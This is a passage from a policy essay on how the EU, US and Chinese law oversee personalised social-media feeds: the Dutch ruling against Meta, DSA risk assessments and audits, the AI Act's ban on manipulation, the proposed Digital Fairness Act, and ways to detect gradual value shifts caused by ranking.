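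The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It reasoned that users deliberately choose the feed not based on profiling, and that they do not decide to undo that choice when they move between sections of an app. The court said that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It found breaches of Article 38 of the Digital Services Act and of Article 27(3), which requires platforms with several ranking options to let users select one easily and at any time. It also considered the design contrary to Article 25.

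The court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find. Meta said that such radical changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users still had the old version until at least mid-March.

Meta appealed but withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, where it was pending in July. The company argues that the Commission and European regulators should handle the matter, rather than national courts. But as Fabbri points out, the Commission had by then issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3).

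The order applies only in the Netherlands, and a Supreme Court ruling for Meta could let the company restore the old design. The order regulates how people leave the profiled feed, but not what that feed contains. People who switch to a chronological feed still follow the accounts they added because the algorithm recommended them, which seemed to matter in the experiment on X.

### Risk assessments and the cases against TikTok and Meta

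Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommender systems, at least once a year. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must also assess these risks before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Ranking everyone's feed by values might be such a feature. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, such as testing and adapting their algorithms.

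The Commission has used these articles in several cases on personalisation. All have reached only preliminary findings, which the company can contest before a decision. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender among TikTok's addictive features. *Addictive design* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the Commission reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram in July.

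In November 2026 the European Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image are shown more and more of them. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* adds that the Commission believes TikTok gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something, so the "not interested" button may not be enough to change a feed.

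Kaplan and colleagues found that the same button worked well, but their test accounts used it more persistently than most people would, so the two findings are compatible.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, test its algorithm regularly and make its controls easier to use. Dropping viewing time would change the ranking objective, which the Dutch ruling did not do. According to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that its users have direct control over what they see.

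The Commission has not yet fined a company under the DSA over how it ranks a social media feed. By early December 2026 it had made preliminary findings in 20 cases and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. It fined the online retailers Temu and AliExpress, and it fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The Commission answers complaints about its caution by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that an investigation into the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms continues. That case is the closest to the problem of an owner who quietly promotes or demotes certain views.

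A risk assessment may achieve little on its own. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission said in December 2026 that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements in its first four annual reports, but that the risk had stayed largely unchanged throughout. If a measurable risk can persist through four reports, a company could easily overlook a change in users' priorities that it does not measure.

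Article 37 of the DSA also requires platforms to pay for an annual audit by an independent firm. The auditors assess whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. They can test algorithms, but their task is to judge compliance, so they could find a risk assessment thorough even if no one had asked users about their values.

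### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. It could cover chatbots as well as feeds, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation applies only if several conditions hold together:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
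- These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires materially distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique.

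Martin's status feed would probably fall outside both. The posts about watches and promotions may all be accurate, and his priorities changed over two years, with no single decision that a regulator could trace to the feed. Insecurity about status is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. The case against the platform would be stronger if it had picked him out because he was unemployed and in debt, and steered him towards expensive loans.

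The Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. They treat personalised recommendations as lawful if these are based on transparent algorithms and on users' own preferences and controls. This is sensible, since a ban on all personalised influence would also cover a music service that introduces someone to jazz. But this approach assumes that the system does not shape users' preferences, which feedback loops can make untrue.

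The law's preamble recognises harms that accumulate over time, and a company need not have intended the harm. It is harder to prove that a feed impaired someone's decisions and that significant harm followed. To prove this, a regulator would need the measured effects that are missing from disclosures under the DSA.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), the Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions, and the act would apply only 12 months after entering into force. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's online safety, would together put the term "addictive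 design" into the operative provisions of EU law for the first time.

The proposal would extend the DSA's rule on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every trader with an online interface. It would also make enforcement easier. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a company that broke the new rules, including those on addictive design, would be acting unfairly even if nobody showed that the practice was likely to distort consumers' decisions. The need to show such distortion is one of the main obstacles in Article 5 of the AI Act.

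Another change would explicitly treat continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Consumer law could then apply to a design that keeps people scrolling even if they never buy anything.

For adults, the Commission proposes an option to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. Several members of the European Parliament consider this too weak, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Socialists and Democrats want non-personalised recommendations by default and addictive features only for users who ask for them. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, likewise objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that users still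 have to do too much of the work.

Evidence that many people never find the controls they already have supports the critics. But if personalisation were off by default, as the critics propose, some people who prefer a personalised feed would have to find the setting that restores it. Under either default, an overseer can't learn from the switch what weights the feed uses or how it affects the people who keep it.

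### American feeds for minors and Chinese "mainstream values"

American states have concentrated on children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent agrees. The term broadly covers feeds that select or order user-generated posts using information linked to the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts by accounts the user has asked to follow. The New York law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for applying it. California's law applies to users whom a platform knows to be minors, and from 2027 platforms must also work out which users are under 18.

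These definitions depend on the data a feed uses, not on how much time people spend on it. A feed ordered by a teenager's answers to a value questionnaire would probably count as addictive, even if it were calmer than one ranked by engagement, while a chronological feed full of insults would not. The rule is easy to apply, but it does not distinguish harmful personalisation from the kind a user might choose on reflection.

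Platforms argue that laws limiting personalised feeds violate the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open whether this also holds for an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court refused to block California's rules on feeds, partly because whether a feed is protected expression depends on how each company's algorithm works. The court blocked a separate rule requiring platforms to hide the number of likes from minors by default.

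A company that deliberately ranks its feed to promote tolerance expresses a view through that ranking, so it may have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one that only maximises clicks. American states may therefore find it harder to regulate a platform's ranking the more openly the platform promotes its own values.

Lawsuits have also put pressure on companies. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle claims by most US states that it had deliberately designed features to hook children, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. A settlement does not establish whether the claims were true or whether a state may restrict personalised ranking.

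China's rules on algorithmic recommendations, in force since March 2022, give users some stronger rights than the DSA does. Providers must explain the basic principles and purpose of their algorithms. They must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags that describe their personal characteristics. A user who found a "tradition" tag could therefore remove it, which is close to the access an overseer needs to an inferred profile. Providers able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities and submit an assessment of them.

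The same rules require providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and to promote matching content in prominent places, such as home pages and lists of popular searches. The state therefore helps decide which values a feed promotes, and a user who deletes every tag will still receive this content. Registration gives the authorities a close view of the algorithm, but it cannot protect users from values that the authorities want to promote.

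### How an audit works

Auditors and researchers have four main ways to test a feed. The simplest uses test accounts controlled by software. An auditor might create 100 pairs of identical accounts and have one account in each pair linger over stories about burglaries. If those accounts later receive more posts about security than the others, the lingering probably caused the difference. Auditors can use test accounts for experiments that would be wrong to run on vulnerable people. But the accounts have no values that could change, they behave more consistently than people do, and a platform may recognise them and treat them differently.

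Donated data come from real users, who can request their records from a platform under the GDPR and pass them on. The records may span years and include what people did on their phones, where most browsing happens. But the company may leave some data out of the file, such as posts that a user scrolled past. The records also cannot show what would have happened with another feed, and people who donate may differ from those who don't.

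An auditor can look for hidden weights by using a browser extension that records the feed as it appears on the user's screen. Suppose users have set dominance to −0.2. The auditor collects 500 pairs of posts that are alike in every measured way, except that one post in each pair expresses more dominance. If that post ranks higher in 300 pairs, chance is a very unlikely explanation, since random ordering would seldom produce more than about 275. The platform must be promoting dominance or something correlated with it. For example, the more dominant posts may rank higher because they attract more replies, and the auditor cannot distinguish this from a weight that the owner added on purpose. The test also fails if the auditor's labels differ much from the platform's, and it misses posts that the platform never selected.

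Platforms can run the most informative tests. They can randomly assign millions of people to different versions of a feed, on phones as well as computers, and know exactly what differed. But outsiders depend on the company to choose the outcomes and share the results, and the academic who assessed Meta's 2020 election studies thought this had limited the researchers' independence.

Article 40 of the DSA could reduce this dependence. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and give information used to personalise recommendations and the results of tests on new features as examples of such data. Researchers can also seek access to public data without the full approval procedure. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 concerned access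 to public data, according to the Czech news report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* from ČT24. Part of the fine against X also concerned public data, so neither case shows whether companies will hand over the results of their experiments.

### Would anyone notice a gradual shift in values?

None of these duties would reliably reveal a shift in users' values. A regulator could argue that a large shift affects civic discourse or well-being and so belongs in an Article 34 assessment. But the article doesn't require platforms to measure values, and if nobody has surveyed users about their values, researchers have no answers to request. Click records are a poor substitute for survey answers, as the burglary example showed.

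Testing each new feature separately would not solve the problem either. Suppose a platform changes its ranking ten times in a year, and each change raises the importance users give to achievement by 0.01 standard deviations (SD). By the formula used earlier for a single survey, an experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting one such change. Smaller experiments would probably detect none of the ten. If the effects add up, they total 0.1 SD after a year, which an experiment could detect with the same probability using only about 1,570 people per group, or about 2,700 for the least reliably measured value.

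A regulator could require platforms to keep a few thousand randomly chosen volunteers on the January version of the ranking until December. These volunteers and a similar group whose ranking continued to be updated would fill in the Portrait Values Questionnaire at the start and the end. The platform would report the differences between the groups, and independent researchers would check the analysis.

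This would reveal the combined effect of one year's changes, but not any influence that both versions share. Measuring that shared influence would require giving some volunteers a very different feed, such as a chronological one. People would also drop out, and those in the comparison group would still talk to friends with the new feed. A difference between the groups would show that the feed had changed people's priorities, but the regulator would still have to decide whether that change was acceptable.

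### Trade secrets, privacy and free speech

Companies object that disclosure gives away trade secrets and helps people game the ranking. The second concern is well founded, because if a platform announced that one reply was worth 54 likes, publishers would write posts to provoke replies. But a regulator or auditor can examine the exact weights in confidence while the public gets a general description. The most valuable parts of a recommender are probably its trained model and the data behind it, and an auditor doesn't need either to check a list of value weights. The DSA already lets platforms remove confidential information from published audit reports and ask for changes to a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets. These exceptions need limits, because a platform could otherwise label any embarrassing result confidential.

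Privacy is a more serious difficulty, since an overseer who examines value profiles sees some of the most personal information a platform holds. A browser extension may also record posts by a volunteer's friends, who have not consented. Most checks do not need identifiable profiles. Researchers can work with coded records in a secure system and publish only averages, while users inspect their own scores. Measuring the scores' accuracy would require comparing them with people's own answers, which researchers could do with volunteers.

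The free-speech objection depends on what the law requires. A government that orders feeds to promote particular values plainly interferes with what people read, but a duty to disclose weights or measure effects leaves the choice of values to platforms and users.

American law may let governments require less public disclosure than EU law does. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a US appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought this forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A requirement to report the numerical weight a system gives each value would be more factual, but a company could raise the same objection to publishing its definition of tolerance.
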